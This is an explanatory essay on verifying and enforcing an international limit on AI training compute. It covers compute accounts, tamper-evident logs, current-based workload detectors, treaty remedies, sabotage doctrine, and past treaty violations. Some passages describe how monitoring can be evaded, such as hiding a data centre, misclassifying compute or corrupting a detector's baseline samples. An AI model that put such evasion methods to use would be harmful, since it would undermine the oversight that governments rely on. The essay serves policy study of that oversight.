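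Whether a developer must give notice of crossing a compute threshold depends on which compute counts towards the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU counts more, including compute used to produce synthetic data (training data that another model generates). A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

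These differences matter more than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, but developers now also rely heavily on later methods that can use a lot of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities like these create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make the figures harder to game without discouraging work that reduces risk.

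Records that an accused developer keeps are useful only if it can't secretly rewrite them. One solution is for each entry in a log to include the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. The developer could hide the change by rebuilding every later entry, but not if it has been sending the latest hash to the other parties each day. This makes the log *tamper-evident*, but it doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the developer logged every job.

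### Daley's reference case

Daley's article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China based on these duties. A training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips would be forbidden unless the state declared it in advance and allowed monitoring. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat governed by both states would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it would request *managed access*, an inspection under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The two states would agree beforehand which breaches were significant and what the consequences would be.

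Under this agreement, the state in the example could lawfully have trained its model, or one ten times larger, if it had declared the run in January and let others monitor it. Daley therefore calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap. Both sides go on developing AI and gain only some protection against surprise.

He thinks the bargain is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. The leader is harder to persuade. Suppose both sides think the leader has an 80% chance of being first to the next major advance. Let G be the value of secrecy to whoever gets there first, and L the other side's loss from being surprised. By agreeing to declare its runs, the leader gives up an expected 0.8G and saves an expected 0.2L, so it should sign only if L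 is more than four times G. The follower should sign if L is more than a quarter of G. If G and L are equal, the follower signs and the leader refuses. Both sign only if a surprise harms one side much more than it helps the other, for example because it sets off a costly emergency programme.

Declarations also give away information. Daley points out that even narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what its rival might later infer from the stored reports using better AI. This is awkward for an agreement that relies on late evidence, because late testing requires long storage. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to keep the full records and the other parties to hold only the hashes. Daley would also let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers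 have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he notes that this does not show the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

### Public accounts of computing

A declaration covers one run at a time, whereas Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies account for all of their computing. They want to slow AI development inside companies by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, whose scenario prompted Gan's paper.

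Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. An entry for a research job would also record the job's owner, its code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for internal use of a model would record which model was used and whether its output went into training.

The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable would count as *capabilities* work, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit this line is hard to define exactly. The company would estimate its idle chips separately.

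The result would be a public account of how a company uses its computing, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After a slowdown, it uses 19% for research and 51% for customers. In the blog post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

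The account would describe the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 1% of the computing in those other categories were really capabilities work, one account would have about a 26% chance of including some of it. The chance would rise to about 91% over the eight accounts that cover a sixteen-week run. Readers would still have to recognise the work from the company's description of it.

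An outside auditor would verify each account. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the auditor the two tasks that Baker and colleagues describe, checking declared uses and ruling out hidden ones. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown. They describe several loopholes, mostly ways to leave computing out of the account or put it in the wrong category. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditor.

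That estimate assumes the stronger audit and concerns companies whose owners and home government could insist on one. If the same margin applied to a country with a million H100-equivalents, 60,000 of them could go unaccounted for, nearly twice as many as the hidden data centre in the example holds. Even an exact account might not expose a breach of a training limit, because one very large run and thousands of small experiments fall into the same category. The run in the example would have used 3.2% of that country's chips for sixteen weeks, which would be hard to notice in a category that already takes 64%.

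*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly argues that summary figures such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference are too coarse to catch covert development. Inspectors enforcing a training limit would therefore need access to the log itself to add up the jobs that went into one model.

An auditor who distrusts the log could compare it with physical measurements. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an AI chip's electric current for 23.4 hours, using a coil that works without the operator's help. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the current from permitted work (inference and idling), so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including when any of five strategies was used to try to disguise it. When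 training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector's weak point is its sample of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that sample, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 32,000 chips raised false alarms that often, inspectors would face about 3,600 an hour. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore proposes that the parties study typical false alarms in advance and agree on steps for investigating them, which must end by attributing each one to technical error or malice. If inspectors kept the recordings, they could also compare them with a state's declarations a year later.

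### Checking a wait before use

An agreement or a law could also require developers to wait between training a model and using it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which Lifland and Dean posted on LessWrong in November, defines a *deployment lag* as a rule that AI research may only use models that are at least a given number of months old, or no more capable than models of that age. They think a cap on research computing is about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

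Compute accounts would help to check such a rule because they record when training ended and when an internal job first named the new model. Lifland explains that auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs a restricted model, and that research done by publicly available models does not return to the company. They would also have to account for all of the company's computing, since a restricted model could otherwise run on chips that the accounts don't cover.

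According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. It also said in November that it would delay its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that the only evidence for the run's original date and for the delay comes from Anthropic. The article gives more weight to a similar statement in the company's share prospectus, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

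Dean and Larsen want companies to declare their compute accounts. Companies could start by including them in the safety frameworks that California requires. Later, the accounts could move to financial disclosures or be required under a regulation with real penalties.

### Duties already in law

| Law or bill | Main reporting duty | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after the developer reaches the threshold or learns that it will | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
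| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; usually every three months for summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Report critical safety incidents; send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | 72 hours for incidents; regular intervals for summaries | Introduced in July 2026; not law |

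The EU's rule comes closest to requiring notice when a company crosses a threshold. It can apply before training starts, because a company planning a run of that size usually knows how large it will be, but it covers only models bound for the European market. The American laws mostly concern safety plans and accidents. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman also names Illinois, Colorado and Utah among the active states, though she is describing laws on subjects as varied as discrimination and chatbots for children.

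Internal use of AI models is getting more attention. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, points to a second federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026. The bill would require reports on models that a company uses only internally, including a model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research.

The FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws on frontier safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that this would be permanent, and that nobody could enforce the rules if the responsible Commerce official chose not to. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that after November's elections large majorities in both parties may support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. President Trump could veto stronger measures.

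None of these laws requires a government to report on its own laboratories, and reports to California or the Commerce Department do not go to foreign governments. The laws could still support an international agreement, because a government can only declare what its companies tell it, and a government without such laws might file a false declaration without knowing it.

### Lying and confessing

A state willing to hide a data centre will also be willing to lie about it. Only honest states would then comply with the duty to declare, and they would expose secrets by doing so. A false declaration might even reassure the other parties until it was too late to respond.

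But a false declaration is also evidence. In January the state in the example signs a list of its data centres that omits one. A satellite image from March, a supplier's invoice or the engineer's documents will then contradict a specific, signed and dated statement. The state can hardly say that the rules were unclear or that it miscounted its FLOP. The other parties don't have to discover the lie at the time, since they can check the list again whenever new evidence appears. If the state also had to report every two weeks, it would have filed about 25 false reports by late December.

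Regular declarations also mean that more people would have to lie to hide a violation. Dean and Larsen expect that if executives were liable for errors, a chief executive and board would investigate their own company to be sure its accounts were true. I find this convincing for companies, but much less so for a government whose officials would be lying on orders.

Lenient treatment might bring some breaches to light sooner, and competition law offers a precedent. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically granted immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, according to the department. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. A state with a secret project has no such partners, but its cloud companies, builders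 and chip suppliers might fear one another in the same way. Leniency may therefore work better on these companies than on the government.

Gan's payoffs suggest how generous an offer to a state that confesses could be. Confessing has to be worth more than continuing the breakout, or the state will stay silent. It also has to be worth less than the 2.5 from complying, or states could cheat and then confess without losing anything. If the chance of timely discovery is 60%, continuing is worth 1.88, so an offer worth 2.2 meets both conditions. At the 32% threshold, continuing is worth as much as complying, so no offer can meet both.

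Leniency can therefore add to good detection but can't replace it. A state that knew it faced a 60% chance of discovery would not have cheated, so leniency is aimed at states that misjudged the odds, or whose odds have changed because, say, an engineer has disappeared. A new government might also want to end a project it inherited. The terms should get worse with every month of silence, because a confession in May would come before the ministries had used the model.

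## Penalties and other responses to a proven breach

Suppose the engineer's documents convince the other governments at the end of December that the state trained its model at twice the limit. The state has made no confession that would earn it lenient treatment, and the other governments now have to choose a response. The state's leaders would have tried to predict that response in January, before they started the run.

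### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the arms control debate of his time dwelt too much on catching violations and too little on what would follow. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, weighed four possible consequences for a violator: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé (1961), in *After Detection – What?*, then took the question to a wider public. Brad Roberts, a defence analyst, retraces the argument in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. In outline:

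1. A state that is thinking of cheating asks what it will gain in the end. It may expect the others to find out and cheat anyway, if it believes it can discourage their reaction, get around it or absorb it.
2. World opinion won't hurt the violator for long, because the public forgets quickly.
3. The injured government may hold back as well. The evasion is by then an accomplished fact, and the government may have long-term policies that it doesn't want to endanger.
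4. Political and economic sanctions worry cautious states more than adventurous ones. They are hard to keep up and probably need military measures behind them.
5. Military measures that only restore the earlier balance leave the violator about where it would have been without the agreement. It wins if nobody notices and breaks even if somebody does.
6. A real deterrent therefore has to go beyond restoration. The responder must spend more on defence and also accept the risk of a sharper arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice".

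Iklé was pessimistic that governments would make this sacrifice. A democracy needs public support for it, so he wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. He also expected the people most afraid of nuclear war to resist any military response. Roberts adds that allies sometimes find it more convenient to argue with the United States about its evidence than to act on it. Reluctant allies would have many grounds to dispute papers that one engineer carried into an embassy.

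The fifth step is compatible with Gan's game, although the response to a timely finding there is simply to restart the race, which is close to what Iklé meant by restoration. Restarting the race deters cheating in the game because both countries value the pause much more than the race, at 2.5 against 1.0. If a state valued complying at only 1.2, with everything else unchanged, the chance of timely discovery needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 91%. The prospect of a restored race can therefore restrain a state that wants the agreement, but a state that signed reluctantly needs the harsher treatment Iklé had in mind.

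### What treaty law allows

The other parties' simplest legal option is to stop complying with the agreement themselves. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this after a *material breach*, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Exceeding the compute limit would clearly qualify. A missing declaration might not, unless the drafters had written that declarations are essential.

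If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may terminate it or suspend it in whole or in part. If it has more, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can also act alone to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. When one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a limit on AI training would fit too. The accuser normally has to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. China is a party to the Convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

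A government can also invoke a breach too early. In May 1992 Hungary terminated a treaty about dams on the Danube because Czechoslovakia was building works that would let it divert the river alone. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the construction was not unlawful and that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary's notice. By that reasoning, if an agreement only limited compute, its parties could not suspend it over a secret data centre until a training run exceeded the limit.

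Suspension also releases both sides. If the parties suspended the whole agreement, the violator would no longer have to admit inspectors or stop using its model, and its next large run would be legal. Countermeasures avoid this because the violator remains bound. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, an injured state may temporarily stop meeting some of its own obligations to push the violator back into compliance, as long as the measures are proportionate and don't involve force. Article 60 also lets a treaty set its own rules on breach. An AI agreement could therefore say that after a proven violation the other parties may exceed the limit, while the violator must still open its facilities and stop using the model.

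### What each response would do

| Response | When it takes effect | Cost to the responder | Effect on the violator's lead | Why the violator might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the agreement | After three months' notice, or sooner if urgent | Loses inspections and restraint | None by itself | The others want the agreement to survive |
| Resuming development | Over weeks or months | Development costs and a more dangerous race | Shrinks as the others catch up | The others may fear the race more than the lead |
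| Economic sanctions | Over months or years | Lost trade | Small and indirect | Some governments will want to trade again |
| Cutting off chip supplies | Over a year or more | Lost sales | Slows further progress but leaves the model in use | The state may make its own chips |
| Surrender or deletion of the model | Within days, if the state cooperates | Little | Ends it only if no copy or discovery remains | Nobody can confirm that every copy is gone |
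| Sabotage or force | Within hours or weeks | Retaliation, possibly war | Stops use at scale, but the weights may survive | Attacking a nuclear power is very dangerous |

Sanctions have a mixed record even when governments impose them. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, judged about a third of twentieth-century cases at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Asking a major power to give up a lead in AI would be a larger demand than many of those cases involved.

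A cut in chip supplies is more closely tied to the offence, but it works slowly. On Gan's assumptions about the growth of computing, a state that received no new chips for six months would still do research at 71% of the speed it would otherwise have reached. After a year, it would have a quarter of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had, and its research would run at half the speed. Confiscating three quarters of the chips the state already owns would immediately halve its research speed and cut the number of copies of the model it could run by three quarters.

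Both measures depend on who makes the chips. A state with its own factories can partly replace imports. The United States also has less left to threaten China with, because it already restricts chip sales there. Controls that apply whether or not China complies can't serve as a penalty. To use them as one, the United States would have to relax them as part of the agreement and be ready to reimpose them.

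Roberts also counts defensive preparations among the responses to a breach, such as protecting troops against an illegal chemical weapon. The AI equivalent would be repairing the software weaknesses that a prohibited model is likely to find. This reduces the advantage gained from a breakout without punishing anyone. A government can begin on suspicion, since repairing its own networks does no harm if the suspicion is wrong.

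### Resuming development

Resuming development is the only response that directly reduces the violator's lead without force or the violator's cooperation. Suppose a rival has a million H100-equivalents and uses 100,000 of them to match the prohibited run. That run took sixteen weeks on 32,000 chips, so the rival needs about five weeks. If it starts at the end of December and tests the model for two months after training, its ministries can use the model from early April, nine months after the violator's ministries could use theirs. The rival would need to have the data, code and staff ready, and the violator would probably have advanced further by then.

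Restarting in response to a breach revives the race that the agreement existed to prevent. In Gan's game, it raises the probability of a catastrophe from 20% to 40%. Compared with waiting, it lowers the violator's payoff by 2.2 but raises the responder's by only 0.4. Countries that would win no control over AI in either case care only about survival, so they would rather see the violation go unanswered. The injured government may therefore have to restart against the wishes of most of the treaty's members.

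Gan gives the condition under which the threat is credible. A country restarts if the control it recovers is worth more to it than the additional cost and danger:

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Here p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when one country develops AI, and p₂ is the chance when two do. Z is the value of strategic control, χ is the country's share of it in a race, and Y is the value of survival apart from control. The costs of developing and pausing are c and d. With the values used so far, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the country restarts.

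The decision to restart would reverse if a race between two countries carried more than a 53% chance of catastrophe, or if the responder expected less than a one-third share of control. The first condition means that a government that joined the agreement because it thinks such models are too dangerous for anyone to build has the least credible threat to build one. Roberts describes a similar problem with germ weapons. The United States gave up its own arsenal in 1969 and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russian cheating. As for the second condition, a responder may well expect less than a third if it learns of the model eight months after the run ended and has to catch up with a state that has been using it since July.

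Gan's game doesn't cover that situation because it ends after a successful breakout, so nobody can punish the violator late. The condition above can still show when a late restart would be rational, but Gan calculates the dates on the assumption that late penalties are worth nothing.

The game also assumes that every finding is true, but a real responder has to judge how likely that is. If the breach is real, restarting gains the responder 0.4. If the accusation is false, restarting turns a working agreement worth 2.5 into a race worth 1.0, a loss of 1.5. Restarting is therefore worth the risk only if the breach is at least 79% likely. The 90% confidence that Baker and colleagues mention would meet this threshold, but a suspicion based on satellite images alone probably would not. Milder and more reversible steps, such as asking for access or pausing chip deliveries, make sense at lower confidence.

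The speed of the response also matters. Gan finds that if the leader needs a month to restart, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 14.8 of the pause instead of month 18.9. When monitoring costs half as much, the first month of delay shortens the agreement by only about one month, because the countries have slack. A government can shorten the delay by keeping a research team and a prepared training run in reserve, but the same preparations would help it cheat, and its rivals will notice that.

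In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Koch, Scheber and Guthe advise the United States to decide before signing an agreement which violations are most likely and how it would respond to each. They admit that a government may not like to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat, but they think being seen to prepare is what deters cheating. They also warn against red lines that the government isn't prepared to enforce.

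An AI agreement could include such a plan in its text, for example by letting each injured party carry out one monitored run of the same size as the prohibited one. This would limit the race by capping the response, but it would only restore the balance. By Iklé's logic, the parties would also have to leave the violator worse off, for example by permanently cutting its permitted stock of chips.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

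One of the most detailed proposals for a compute limit is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. Enforcement begins with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, members may use whatever other means they have "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Much of this is aimed at states outside the agreement and at rogue actors. The two founders could plausibly agree to act against a third country, but if one of them were the violator, the council would consist of that country and its accuser.

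Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that their plan leaves so many chips in existence that a state could break out quickly. They estimate that without the existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to build what a breakout requires. They accept the shorter warning time because they want people to keep using today's AI. They are optimistic that strong verification backed by political will can stop a breakout, though Iklé expected that will to be missing. They acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

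Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, published a separate draft online, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten seats would rotate among regions. Each member would have one vote and no veto. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site they suspect. With all members voting, eight could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection.

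The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so the accuser need not prove the developer's intentions or the model's abilities. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The hidden data centre in the example could perform up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in sixteen weeks, so to deny a breach the state would have to claim that its chips had averaged at most about 0.3% of their top speed. Hiding the data centre would also be a breach, since the draft requires parties to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. When the agency decides that a declared run has broken the treaty, it must give all parties enough information for each government to judge the finding for itself.

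Under the draft, a party that discovers a training run over the limit in its own jurisdiction must report it and, if it is still going, halt it. If the run has already ended, only the duty to report applies. A separate article on "protective actions" covers the use of force, and the draft's process for settling disputes is meant to keep unnecessary protective actions to a minimum.

Another model is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on keeping the sanctions lifted, a permanent member could use its veto only to bring them back. In an AI agreement, this design would prevent a violator on the council from vetoing its own penalty. It would also give a single accuser great power to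 act on weak evidence, so it is better suited to trade penalties than to restarting an AI race.

### Sabotage before the run is finished

Some strategists would rather threaten to stop a training run than punish it afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that any state seeking sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The three call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with espionage and covert interference with a training run, then move to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The three think the major AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want states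 to spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of their projects.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM has to work earlier, because sabotage can stop a run but can't recall finished weights. In the example, an attack would have to come between January and late April. If the agreement contained only a compute limit, saboteurs would have just the last eight weeks to attack an actual breach. After the discovery in December, they could still wreck the data centre and shut down hundreds of thousands of copies, but the state could run the model elsewhere on a smaller scale.

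Gan's figures show that this timing is hard to achieve. Monitoring just sufficient to deter a violation at the start of the pause would produce a finding during the sixteen-week run only 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 32% takes more than three times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 2.8, while an agreement is worth 1.5. Even if sabotage reduced the violator's payoff to zero, monitoring would still cost 1.8.

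Critics have focused on the same weakness. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival watching chips and data centres could miss progress from better methods, and could also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. In RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because a state can't be confident that an attack would disable a rival's AI work. Scher's colleague David Abecassis says in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat needs clearer red lines.

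Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines and that espionage can reveal much about large AI projects. The espionage argument is persuasive for companies with thousands of staff on ordinary office networks, but less so for a small military team in an undeclared building, where an agreement most needs help. Attackers would also have a legal problem, because the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack.

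Some evidence suggests that threats of force work when other pressure fails. Koch and colleagues examined four proven violations of arms agreements and concluded from three of them that military threats may be the most effective way to bring a reluctant state into compliance. They studied only agreements that had been violated, which could skew the sample, but they argue that arms agreements nobody has violated are rare. In those three cases, however, the violator was much weaker than the states threatening it. The United States and China could not threaten each other in the same way without risking nuclear war.

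### Can a state prove that it deleted a model?

Under the general law on state responsibility, a state that breaks an obligation owes restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible. For a prohibited model, this would require destroying the weights and whatever the state made from them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has imposed something similar on companies. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo storage app to train facial recognition software, to delete the models it had developed with users' pictures and confirm the deletion in writing. It issued similar orders in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in a diet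 app, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

The wording of these orders is useful to treaty drafters because it covers products derived from the forbidden material. A treaty clause worded the same way would cover a smaller model distilled from the prohibited one, which a ban on the original weights alone would miss.

The orders are less helpful on verification. The FTC relied on the companies' written confirmation, their duty to keep records, and the prospect of penalties or prosecution for lying, and did not search for hidden copies. Officials in the example's state would face no court that could punish them for lying. Deletion can also be a light penalty. Everalbum said it had already released a newer model trained without the users' pictures, so it was giving up an old product.

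Inspectors can check that a particular drive no longer holds a model by filling it with their own random data and later asking for randomly chosen parts of that data back. If the drive has to store all of the data, it has no room left for the weights. The test works only if the inspectors know the drive's true capacity and can stop it from passing the data to another machine. It also doesn't cover drives they have never seen.

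Immediate deletion would also destroy evidence about the run, so the state should hand over a copy of the weights first. If rival governments received the weights directly, each would have the prohibited model. A safer method is to encrypt the copy and divide the key among several parties, so that inspectors can open it only when all the parties agree and only in a data centre the parties jointly supervise.

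Even a state that honestly deletes the model can repeat the training run in sixteen weeks if it keeps its data, code and 32,000 hidden chips. Losing the chips as well would be a much heavier penalty. They are worth roughly $1 billion, at about $30,000 each, and without them the state would have to repeat the run on declared chips, where inspectors could catch it, or build another secret data centre.

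A promise of deletion is still worth demanding, for the same reason as a declaration. If an official signs a statement in January that no copy exists, and in June another engineer leaves with proof that the ministries are still using one, the other parties have a new breach to act on.

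## What happened when other treaties were found broken late

In the example, eight months pass between the end of the prohibited run and the engineer's visit to the embassy. Violations of other treaties have stayed hidden for much longer, and those cases are the best evidence of what late proof can achieve. In some of them the violator returned to compliance, and in others the treaty ended.

### A banned gas in the atmosphere

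Factories used to make insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned its production worldwide from 2010, and governments reported under the treaty that production had stopped. Old foam and cooling equipment went on leaking the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster each year. From about 2013 it fell more slowly instead. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that emissions had risen about 25% above their 2002–2012 average (NOAA, *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*), so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

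Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites, which is enough to estimate the world total but not to find a source. To do that, scientists used wind data to trace plumes of polluted air that reached two stations in eastern Asia. A 2019 study attributed at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) adds that the region's emissions of two related chemicals, the raw material for CFC-11 and a gas that factories usually make alongside it, rose and fell in a similar pattern. This suggests new production and not just leaks from old foam.

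China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for producers, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) notes that Chinese inspections in late 2018 and 2019 found much less production than the measurements implied. Global emissions still fell by 26% in a year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average for 2008–2012. Eastern China's emissions fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to about 5,000. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

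It is harder to say what caused the fall in emissions. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* says that the studies and investigations led to a Chinese crackdown, and Montzka and colleagues also think enforcement was probably the cause. But eastern China's emissions were already lower in 2018 than in the previous four years, so part of the fall may have come before the announcement. Nobody knows where the rest of the extra emissions came from, because the monitoring stations don't cover enough of the world. The improvement seems to have lasted. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a continuing fall in CFC-12, which factories make alongside CFC-11.

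Manufacturers probably put most of the new CFC-11 into foam, where it will keep leaking out for many years even though production has stopped. Montzka and colleagues estimate that this added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock that has yet to escape, an increase of 6% to 45%. They expect limited damage to the ozone layer as long as production stays down.

### A biological weapons programme

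The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries signed it in April 1972 and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in 1974, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes and factories that eventually employed at least 30,000 people, many of whom worked on weapons. The Soviet Union was therefore in breach from the day the convention took effect.

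The first outward sign was an accident in early April 1979, when staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count of 96 cases and 66 deaths, and notes that witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, although natural anthrax almost always infects the skin and these victims had inhaled it.

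The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and was told the story about the meat, which some Western scientists found plausible for years. Local pathologists had kept tissue from the autopsies, and in 2016 researchers published *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. Good physical evidence of the outbreak lasted almost four decades. But the outbreak could show only that the plant had handled anthrax, and it revealed little about the size of the programme.

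Discovering this took insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, confirmed this after he reached the United States in 1992. Pasechnik is the closest historical match to the engineer in the example, except that he came forward 14 years after the breach began. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation and ordered an end to it. Russia let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before the experts had seen the military laboratories. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

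Other governments never found a response that forced the Soviet Union to stop. To the extent that Soviet policy changed, it was because the government fell.

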